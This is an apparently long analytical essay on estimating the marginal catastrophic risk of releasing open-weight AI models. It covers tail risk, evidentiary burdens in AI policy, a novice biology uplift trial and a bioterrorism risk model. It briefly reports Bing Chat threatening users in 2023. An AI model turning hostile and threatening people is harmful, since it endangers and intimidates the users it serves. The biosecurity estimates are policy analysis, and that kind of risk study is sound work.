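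He also noted that the theorem does not include a policy. It concerns how bad the future might be, while a decision depends on how much an action changes that future. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice of policy, however large the expected loss from them. Likewise, natural pandemics may have an enormous expected loss, but it cancels out of the marginal formula if publishing a model's weights does not affect it. This is an advantage of marginal assessment, but it gives no reassurance about a release that makes the worst outcomes more likely.

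By 2011, Weitzman and Nordhaus held fairly close positions. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) restated his view as the claim that it is implausible for unlikely but very harmful events to have little influence on the analysis. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that such events require careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis stops being appropriate. On either view, an assessment that measures only typical harm is incomplete.

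### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose now that an assessor has avoided all these mistakes and calculated that the added risk of a disaster is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not simply adopt her figure, because it is the probability of the disaster *if her argument is sound*. Writing $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

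$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of disaster if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 times 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, so more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

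If this were the estimate for Release B, the correction would reverse the ranking. At a probability of one in a million, the $1 trillion disaster adds an expected $1 million a year, less than the $5 million from Release A's frauds. At eleven in a million, it adds $11 million, more than the frauds.

A one-in-1,000 chance of serious error is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions follow honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An analysis can also be wrong when its arithmetic is right. The general theory may be false, or the analyst may have applied a good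 theory to a model of the situation that leaves out something important. In an AI assessment, the missing factor might be an attacker who combines two systems that the testers examined separately.

Physicists considered a similar question before switching on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below $10^{-40}$.

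*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* argues that a probability this small is far less reliable than it looks, because the chance of a mistake in deriving it is vastly larger. The strength of the collider's safety case therefore depended on how good the physics was, and hardly at all on whether the exponent was 40 or 30, though this does not mean that the collider was dangerous.

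Ord and colleagues argue that an error in estimating a moderate probability could go in either direction, but an estimate of one in a million has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. This argument is weaker for marginal risk, which is the difference between two probabilities and can be negative because a release might also prevent disasters. If an assessor has overlooked a way in which open-weight models help to detect epidemics, correcting the mistake would lower her estimate of the marginal risk, possibly below zero. She therefore has to ask which errors are likely, and whether they would affect the estimated risk with the release differently from the estimated risk without it.

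Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no assessment could be good enough. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong. For an open-weight model, the two arguments might come from a laboratory experiment with novices and a separate study of how past attackers failed. A second team running the same test on the same model would add much less, because it could repeat the first team's mistake.

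### Where the probabilities have to come from

The one-in-1,000 chance of error and the 1% risk in the previous example were invented, as were the frauds, so these calculations don't provide a probability for any actual model. If the risk given a flawed analysis were 0.1% instead of 1%, the total risk would be about two in a million, the expected loss would be about $2 million, and Release A would again be the worse of the two. The releases are equal when Release B adds a yearly risk of one in 200,000, and no available record could show whether a real model's risk is above or below that level.

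A marginal assessment needs the probability of disaster that one release adds, which could be tiny even if the total probability of disaster from AI is not. Some people conclude that tiny probabilities should not influence decisions at all, because otherwise anyone could block anything by describing a sufficiently horrible outcome, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this objection does not apply to AI, because the people raising the alarm claim probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. But those claims concern AI in general, so they do not show that the objection fails for the release of a single open-weight model.

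The essay is more convincing about rough estimates. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, its engineers had no large set of trials from which to calculate the risk, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. Often people have only imprecise and disputed expert judgements to go on, and choosing to do nothing is also a decision. For a developer, delay may at least allow time to learn more.

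To apply the formula to a real release, an assessor would need more than a capability test. Tse and colleagues propose estimating likelihood and severity from four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. A capability test mainly informs the third. The others require estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and how far the damage would spread. An error in any of these estimates can change the expected loss as much as an error about the model itself.

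## Does the demand for evidence favour harms that are easy to measure?

Frequent harms such as fraud leave far more evidence of marginal risk than an engineered pandemic that has never happened. Some critics argue that officials who demand such evidence before acting have therefore decided in advance which dangers they will act on. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument most fully in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

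One of Casper and colleagues' main examples is the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent severe future harms from advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, but they object to a standard so high that policymakers systematically neglect some risks because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers.

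### Why the evidence is uneven

Companies disclose only part of what they know about the dangers of their systems, and they leave some of it unrecorded. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers lost a chance to learn how similar behaviour might arise in a more powerful system. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting known dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court.

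Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can train a language model to stop making openly offensive statements about a group of people and easily check whether it has stopped. It is much harder to detect whether the model still describes that group in subtly different terms. Standardised tests do not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected how capable a model was.

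A lack of precedent can be even more misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and this record made it easier to dismiss warnings about the tenth. Nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28% per launch, by the same calculation as for disaster-free years. Casper and colleagues fear that people who look only at observed harm would be just as unprepared for an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

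Casper and colleagues add that the companies facing regulation produce or pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. The paper also cites a study reporting that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them.

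Most of these distortions affect evidence about common harms as well as rare catastrophes. Subtle prejudice in a chatbot's everyday answers, for example, is very common but hard to measure. A company that doesn't report problems could conceal a rise in ordinary fraud as easily as a near miss with a pathogen. Only the lack of precedent directly concerns rare catastrophes, and it would remain even if every company were completely honest.

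Casper and colleagues also give examples of the biases but do not measure how much any of them has changed policy, and the seven studies rated under the 2024 framework are too few to show this. Testers can gather some evidence about the risk of a pandemic, for example by checking whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, and several large developers already publish results of tests for biological misuse. However, these results describe an early step towards a catastrophe, so an official who asks for demonstrated harm may not count them.

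### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the call for more research

History also partly supports the critics. Casper and colleagues draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, to describe how industries responded to warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each time, companies stressed the remaining doubts and said it was too early to act.

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who wrote three such passages. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990, and the third is from Lofgren's 2024 letter about the California bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company resist regulation and later regretted it. He wrote that a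 demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it does not show that asking for evidence is unreasonable, because people with bad motives can make reasonable requests. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. They do not look at false alarms, where a demand for evidence might have prevented a needless rule, so their cases cannot show how often waiting for evidence was a mistake.

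Tobacco is also an awkward example for anyone worried about rare catastrophes, because smoking killed large numbers of people every year and researchers could count the deaths. The industry denied evidence that already existed. The tobacco case shows that a determined company can delay action even on a frequent, measurable harm, which is a different complaint from the one about pandemics.

The ozone layer and the climate are closer parallels. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and looked for it because of that prediction. An official who insisted on observed damage would have dismissed their warning. But those scientists could measure small early changes in the atmosphere, while an engineered pandemic may give no such gradual warning.

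### A research question or a burden of proof

People use marginal risk both as a research question and as a condition for regulation, and the two are easy to confuse. A researcher can ask how much a release adds to the danger and report whatever she finds, including that she does not know. A policymaker can also require someone to demonstrate the added risk before anyone writes a new rule. Under that requirement, the developer may go ahead if there is no evidence of added risk, even though the research question is still open.

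In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) treats marginal risk as a burden of proof. He argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. So far, he says, discussion of those risks consists largely of research questions and hypotheticals. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and therefore has a financial stake in how governments regulate them.

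His financial interest does not make him wrong. Existing laws cover much of what criminals do with computers, and he reasonably points to failed policies such as attempts to add backdoors to encryption. But laws against computer crime work largely by punishing people after the crime, which is of little use once a pandemic has started.

Casado also changes the meaning of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the amount that open models add to the risk society faces, but Casado defines it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that doubled the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic could pose a large marginal risk under Kapoor and colleagues' definition but might pose none under Casado's, because governments have long known about engineered pandemics.

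His evidence that AI is safe is mostly that predicted disasters did not happen. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in 2019, yet far more powerful models have since had little visible effect on security. He also saw no meaningful example of faked recordings or images distorting the 2024 US presidential election. These are fair points against predictions of those particular harms, but a few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against the risk of a rare one.

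A burden of proof can reverse an official's priorities even if she knows the size of every loss. Take the two invented releases again. Suppose she is 95% sure that Release A adds $5 million a year in fraud. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that Release B makes the $1 trillion disaster any more likely, but if it does, it adds an expected $100 million a year. Allowing for her doubts, the two figures are

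$$A:\ 0.95 \times \$5\text{m} = \$4.75\text{m}, \qquad B:\ 0.10 \times \$100\text{m} = \$10\text{m}$$

Removing either risk for $2 million a year would be worthwhile, and removing B would do about twice as much good as removing A. But if she may act only on risks that probably exist, she can act on A and must ignore B. Under that standard, her decision depends on how confident she is that a risk exists, regardless of how much harm it could do. Frequent harms meet the standard more easily because records of them make people confident that the risk exists.

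This is the most convincing form of the critics' charge. It does not depend on anyone's motives, but it requires the official to have some basis for her 10%.

### Where the framework's researchers stand

In their 2024 framework, Kapoor and colleagues present marginal risk mainly as a subject for research and never say that governments must wait for proof. Their advice to policymakers is more ambiguous. They write that further measures "can be considered" once researchers have shown a significant marginal risk, which does not explicitly rule out considering them earlier. Their example is protecting likely targets, which few people would oppose even without proof.

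They are stricter about rules that would burden developers of open models, arguing that governments should impose high compliance costs only if they can sufficiently justify the effect on those developers. They encourage developers to be open about their safety practices but do not ask them for a comparable justification before they publish weights. The framework therefore leans towards putting the burden of proof on governments, although it does not say so explicitly.

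*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024) came closer to stating the demand for evidence. It says that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard". Seven of its seventeen authors had worked on the marginal-risk framework. The paper does not define "highly committal". A ban on publishing weights surely qualifies, and a duty to report test results probably does not.

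The same statement partly answers the critics. It recommends marginal-risk studies of a wide range of harms, including biological and "extreme" risks, and calls for early warnings from laboratory tests as well as real incidents. Its most useful proposal is a blueprint that would link possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular capability, to policy responses agreed in advance. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, likened this to "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises specified protections if its model reaches a specified capability.

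Under the blueprint, a model's capability can trigger a response before anyone is hurt, so the blueprint does not have to favour harms that already happen. Bommasani and colleagues also hoped that people who disagree about the likelihood of a disaster could still agree on what to do. That may be too optimistic, because they will probably disagree about the trigger too. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is almost impossible will want a much higher threshold than someone who expects one. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to test for the capability before releasing the weights.

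Casper and colleagues found the statement's milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because nobody could tell when researchers had met them. They also reported that five of the seventeen signatories had commercial affiliations that the statement did not disclose. One was Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, which publishes the Llama models. The framework had listed her under Meta, but the statement gave only her university. A note added in October 2024 said that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Leaving out the affiliations was a serious fault in a political statement, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

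In July 2025 all seventeen, joined by three others, restated their position and declared commercial interests. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, including in the tobacco and fossil-fuel cases. They still defended marginal risk, arguing that comparing AI with older technology helps to identify which dangers are new and where to intervene.

Their summary of the evidence nevertheless fits the critics' prediction rather well. They listed scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material among the harms that already occur, but found only partial evidence of biological attacks, AI-assisted hacking and loss of control over AI systems. They treated the disagreement among experts as a reason for governments to help produce more evidence rather than to ignore the less established dangers.

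### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that the same ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help reduce it.

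They list fifteen such goals, including registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions against the list. The United States and the United Kingdom each fully met only one goal, having a government institute for AI. That July, the seventeen researchers and their new colleagues similarly proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and give independent researchers legal protection.

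Governments that act early may adopt useless rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules that produce evidence avoid much of it, and both supporters and critics of the demand for evidence now favour them. Even the critics accept that thin evidence can count against a substantive rule, such as a ban on publishing weights.

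Open-weight models make this compromise harder to apply, because their developers can neither monitor use nor shut down copies. Casper and colleagues account for the copies by limiting their goal on shutdown procedures to systems under the developer's control. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests before release, when nobody yet knows how people will modify the model.

Process rules can also burden open developers more than closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues warned that open developers would struggle to comply with watermarking rules that applied regardless of how users had adapted the model. Labelling AI-generated content is one of the critics' fifteen goals. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that major developers have already promised to do what even the most demanding process rules would require.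 But the developers they name are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were then known mainly for closed models, so these promises are less reassuring for a small group that publishes weights.

Another concern is that the information these rules produce might lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it did, it would be because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer to people who want evidence before stricter rules.

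California also ended up with a broader idea of evidence than Newsom's veto had implied. In the month of the veto, he asked three academics to advise him on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers use modelling, simulation, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, as well as observed harms. It argues that the science of AI is too immature for the strict standards of medicine, where randomised trials often come first. An official who follows this advice can consider a pandemic that has never happened, but still has to decide how much a simulated death should count against a recorded fraud, and experts will disagree about the probabilities.

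### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two of the framework's researchers, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction should have no place in policy. They argue partly on grounds of political legitimacy, holding that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give restricting open models as an example of a burdensome policy that would need a better justification.

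A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, which means reasoning from past cases. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. There is always some choice about which group of past cases, or reference class, to use. For car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

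A forecaster can also reason deductively, from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often such impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed and the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

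Without either basis, a forecaster can offer only a subjective probability based on her own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation.

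They also argue that a good track record would not help. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who knows it too but never reports less than 1%. Each forecasts a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a standard scoring rule, the average advantage of the better forecaster is roughly $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the 1% floor. The random variation in an average of $N$ scores is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. The difference shows up only when

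$$\sqrt{0.1/N} \ll \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8$$

That is about a hundred million forecasts, and with another common scoring rule it is about a trillion.

The calculation overstates the problem because it includes the 99% of events on which the two forecasters agree. An investigator could look only at the rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, her own figures would imply a probability of only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, that none of them would happen. If none did, that would be some evidence that she was exaggerating. But it would be much easier to find 300 suitable events among factory fires than among AI catastrophes, and skill at forecasting fires might not carry over to AI catastrophes. In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody can show a track record on extinction.

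They think the published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field and because some scoring rules heavily penalise forecasters for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. They set aside most reasons why the estimates might be too low, explaining in a footnote that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric".

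This is a more principled burden of proof than Casado's, because it rests on a view about when a state may limit people's freedom. It still concerns who has to justify themselves, not how likely a catastrophe is. It also applies only to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so their argument does not excuse a developer from estimating the risk before publishing weights.

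### Why a pandemic differs from extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about disasters short of extinction. Those they do mention involve the loss of billions of lives, and they warn that even a 1% chance of such a loss would seem to justify drastic measures. If someone used an open-weight model to help start an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the disaster would be far smaller and much more like past ones.

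Here an assessor has partial reference classes and does not need a theory of superintelligence. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, contrasts AI with terrorism, where analysts have enough data on past deaths to work out a trend. An assessor could use that record to estimate how often people attempt mass killings. She could take possible death tolls from past epidemics, such as the 72 that Cirillo and Taleb compiled, and look for the model's contribution in experiments with novices.

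Each source fits the problem imperfectly. Past terrorists did not have modern AI, and an engineered virus might spread differently from a natural one. Corral's reanalysis showed that even the death tolls from natural epidemics support more than one estimate of the extremes. Attackers and defenders also learn from each other, unlike asteroids, which obey the same physics every year. titotal thinks data of this sort are mostly unreliable in the range that matters. The estimate for a pandemic would therefore be much worse than a car insurer's but better grounded than one for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree.

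One reader of their essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a particular measure would change, but nobody can clearly describe a world in which companies develop powerful AI and make no effort to control it. Marginal assessment reduces this problem because the release of one model has a clearer baseline, the same world with the weights kept private. The assessor still has to imagine that world, but she can at least say how it differs from one in which the weights are released.

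In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus defended the use of probabilities. The reply points out that only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments must still judge whether a particular step would make another nuclear attack more likely. It also describes a Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers and politicians gave conflicting views. Russia invaded on 24 February.

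That example shows that a crowd of forecasters can use scattered information well. But invasions are far more common than nuclear attacks, and one success is weak evidence that anyone can forecast rare catastrophes. The reply is stronger on Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is also an unquantified judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event.

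### What happens when nobody gives a number

Someone can refuse to estimate a risk without treating it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk from AI were negligible. Tighter checks by companies that sell biological materials could qualify, because an attacker might buy those materials with or without a chatbot's help. A government could adopt these checks to reduce the risk of a pandemic without knowing how much AI adds to the risk.

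Restrictions on publishing weights fare differently. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of a policy and $b$ the benefits it would have even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. Let $p$ be the yearly probability of catastrophe that the policy removes, and $L$ the loss. On an expected-loss calculation, the policy is worthwhile if

$$b + pL > c$$

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's test, a policy must help even if $p$ is negligible, so the condition reduces to $b > c$. A restriction whose sole purpose is to prevent a catastrophe has $b = 0$ and fails, even if $p$ is 10%. For this decision, the test has the same effect as setting $p$ to zero.

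An official can improve on this without an exact value of $p$. If a restriction costs $100 million a year and would prevent a $1 trillion loss, it is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by more than one in 10,000. If every credible estimate of the reduction were below that level, she could reject the restriction without settling which estimate was right. If the estimates ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand, the calculation would not settle the choice, and quoting a single figure would hide that. She would still have to choose, and by rejecting the restriction she would be acting as if the reduction were below one in 10,000.

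Another reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", since not knowing how large the risk is also makes it impossible to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They answered that a state should justify limits on what people may do before imposing them, which is a sensible default for most technologies. But a developer cannot recall published weights that turn out to be dangerous, whereas a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless. A lack of evidence is therefore a weaker justification for publishing weights than for launching a closed service that the company can switch off. This does not put the whole burden of justification on the developer, since even a short delay has drawbacks and temporary rules tend to become permanent.

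## Can a measured uplift be turned into an estimate of catastrophic risk?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run an experiment to measure how much the model helps people with laboratory work. To estimate expected deaths, the developer then has to multiply that result by quantities nobody has measured, such as how many people would attempt an attack. The one detailed attempt at this calculation gives usable orders of magnitude, but its answer depends more on judgement than on experiment.

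### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of uplift so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble recreating a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

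Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped people finish, but nine successes are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this evidence alone, AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

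Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, and at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which should contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates call for some caution because the researchers added the analysis after the fact, though several versions of the model gave similar pooled results.

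The AI group also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step, and the group finished the easiest core task about six days sooner. A person who gets further in eight weeks may well finish with more time. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at that task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

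### What the trial can exclude

The trial gives an upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 helped an average novice. A 95% interval calculated from the published counts runs from a completion rate about 10 percentage points higher in the internet group to one about 7 points higher in the AI group. An uplift of 10 points or more over eight weeks therefore looks unlikely.

The trial puts a much weaker limit on uplift that occurs in only a few people. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to succeed where they would otherwise fail, there would be about a 93% chance that none of the 77 participants with AI was such a person. The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model because they can recognise its mistakes.

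Hong and colleagues' result may understate the risk from later models. They warn that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. The result could also overstate the risk, because they supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so their success rates are weak evidence of how many people could succeed without that help.

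The comparison also doesn't quite fit the needs of an assessor of open weights. The control group had no AI, so it provides a pre-AI baseline, but a company that publishes weights in 2026 needs a post-AI one. The models in the trial were closed, though with the classifiers off they resembled open-weight models whose safeguards users have removed. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, some have probably caught up with the models in the trial by now.

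### Six numbers multiplied together

To turn results like these into deaths, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. It covers one threat, an individual or very small group that deliberately starts an epidemic, and multiplies six numbers:

$$\text{deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

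$A$ is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. $L$ is the share of them who could recreate a known virus in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. $R$ is the share who would make the attempt in a given year. $E$ is the probability that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and $D$ is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

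A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues helps estimate only $L$. Righetti estimated the rest from education statistics, past terrorist plots, the history of pandemics, interviews and surveys. He considers the evidence on $A$ and $D$ fairly good and the evidence on $R$ poor. To estimate how often people might try to start an epidemic, he looked at cases as loosely related as attempts to assassinate US presidents. Public records can also miss most attempts. In the United States, they contain about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some of the experts he consulted believed the true number was above ten a year.

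Righetti's summary table mislabels $O$ as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", with values of 67% for biologists with PhDs and 33% for everyone else. These values are success rates. The text defines $O$ as the rate of operational success, and a more detailed table multiplies about 33,000 capable PhD holders by 65% to get roughly 22,000 who could carry out an attack. Taken literally, the label means that trained biologists are twice as likely to be caught as amateurs, when Righetti assumes they are about twice as likely to succeed. The figure for the less expert groups is also inconsistent, at 33% in one table and 26% in others, but this makes little difference to the result.

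In Righetti's main scenario, future AI systems pass two tests. In one, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can recreate a virus from about 1% to 11%. In the other, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000.

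The trial's upper limit of about 7 points suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not passed the first test. The comparison is inexact because Righetti specified a complete procedure over three months, while Hong and colleagues gave people separate, partly simplified tasks over two months.

### How much of the increase comes from the test?

In his scenario, Righetti changed the graduates' laboratory success rate, doubled that of PhD holders, and raised that of the least expert group tenfold. He also doubled the rate at which the two less expert groups would try, on the theory that more people attempt something once it looks feasible. The table separates these changes. Its entries were calculated for this comparison by multiplying his central estimates, so the totals differ slightly from those of his simulations.

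| Group | Number of people | Yearly epidemic probability at baseline | If only graduates' laboratory success rises | Full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| Others who could afford it | 200 million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | | 0.16% | 0.47% | 1.14% |

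The laboratory result would account for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from effects that Righetti considers plausible but that no trial has measured. He states these assumptions in a footnote, and including them is reasonable because leaving them out would mean assuming that AI helps only graduates and leads nobody to try. The second test, on attack plans, changes none of the inputs. Righetti had already given $O$ a high value because people who succeed in the laboratory are likely to be unusually capable, and he assumed that this roughly cancels out any further help from AI.

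The trial included no PhD holders, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in the table. It also left out longer attempts. Righetti combined experts' guesses about how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed. On those figures, people who would keep trying for at least six months, three times as long as the trial, account for about 85% of the graduates' baseline chance of success.

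The trial could have missed novices as rare as one in a thousand whom AI would make capable of an attack. Among Righetti's 20 million graduates, that would be 20,000 people. His other estimates imply that making all of them capable would add only about 80 expected deaths a year, because so few people would ever try. The figure would be much higher if the people whom AI helps most were also the most inclined to attack.

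An assessor can run the same calculation with the trial's actual result. Suppose AI makes both of the less expert groups 1.32 times as likely to succeed, which is the trial's estimate for the core sequence. Their combined baseline contribution of 0.042% then rises by about 0.013 percentage points, or one extra epidemic every 7,500 years. At an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that adds about 330 expected deaths a year. The credible interval runs from about 320 fewer expected deaths a year than the baseline to about 1,400 more. If AI also made PhD holders 1.32 times as likely to succeed, the central estimate would be about 1,300 extra deaths a year.

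These numbers are only an illustration, since they take every other estimate in the chain as given. But they show why a finding of "no significant uplift" is a poor reason to assume zero uplift in an assessment. A trial of 153 people could miss an effect large enough to add hundreds of expected deaths a year, though there may also be no effect.

Righetti warned his reviewers that multiplying guesses for many steps can produce a figure that is too low, because people forget that someone who has passed the early steps is more likely to pass the later ones. The steps can also change together. In his simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised their rate of attempts to one per million people, but exceeded 100,000 when he did both.

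### The median is not the expected loss

The 2,000 and 14,000 that Righetti calls "expected deaths" are medians. He ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a random value for every input from its range and multiplied the values. The range around each median runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. The expected loss is the mean, which is much higher here because a few results are enormous.

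A rough average can be recovered from the published range by assuming that the results are lognormal, as Corral did for past epidemics. This is arithmetic on Righetti's figures and not a result of his. In logarithms, the 5th and 95th percentiles each lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so for the AI scenario

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(305{,}000/1{,}200)}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 1.68, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 4.1$$

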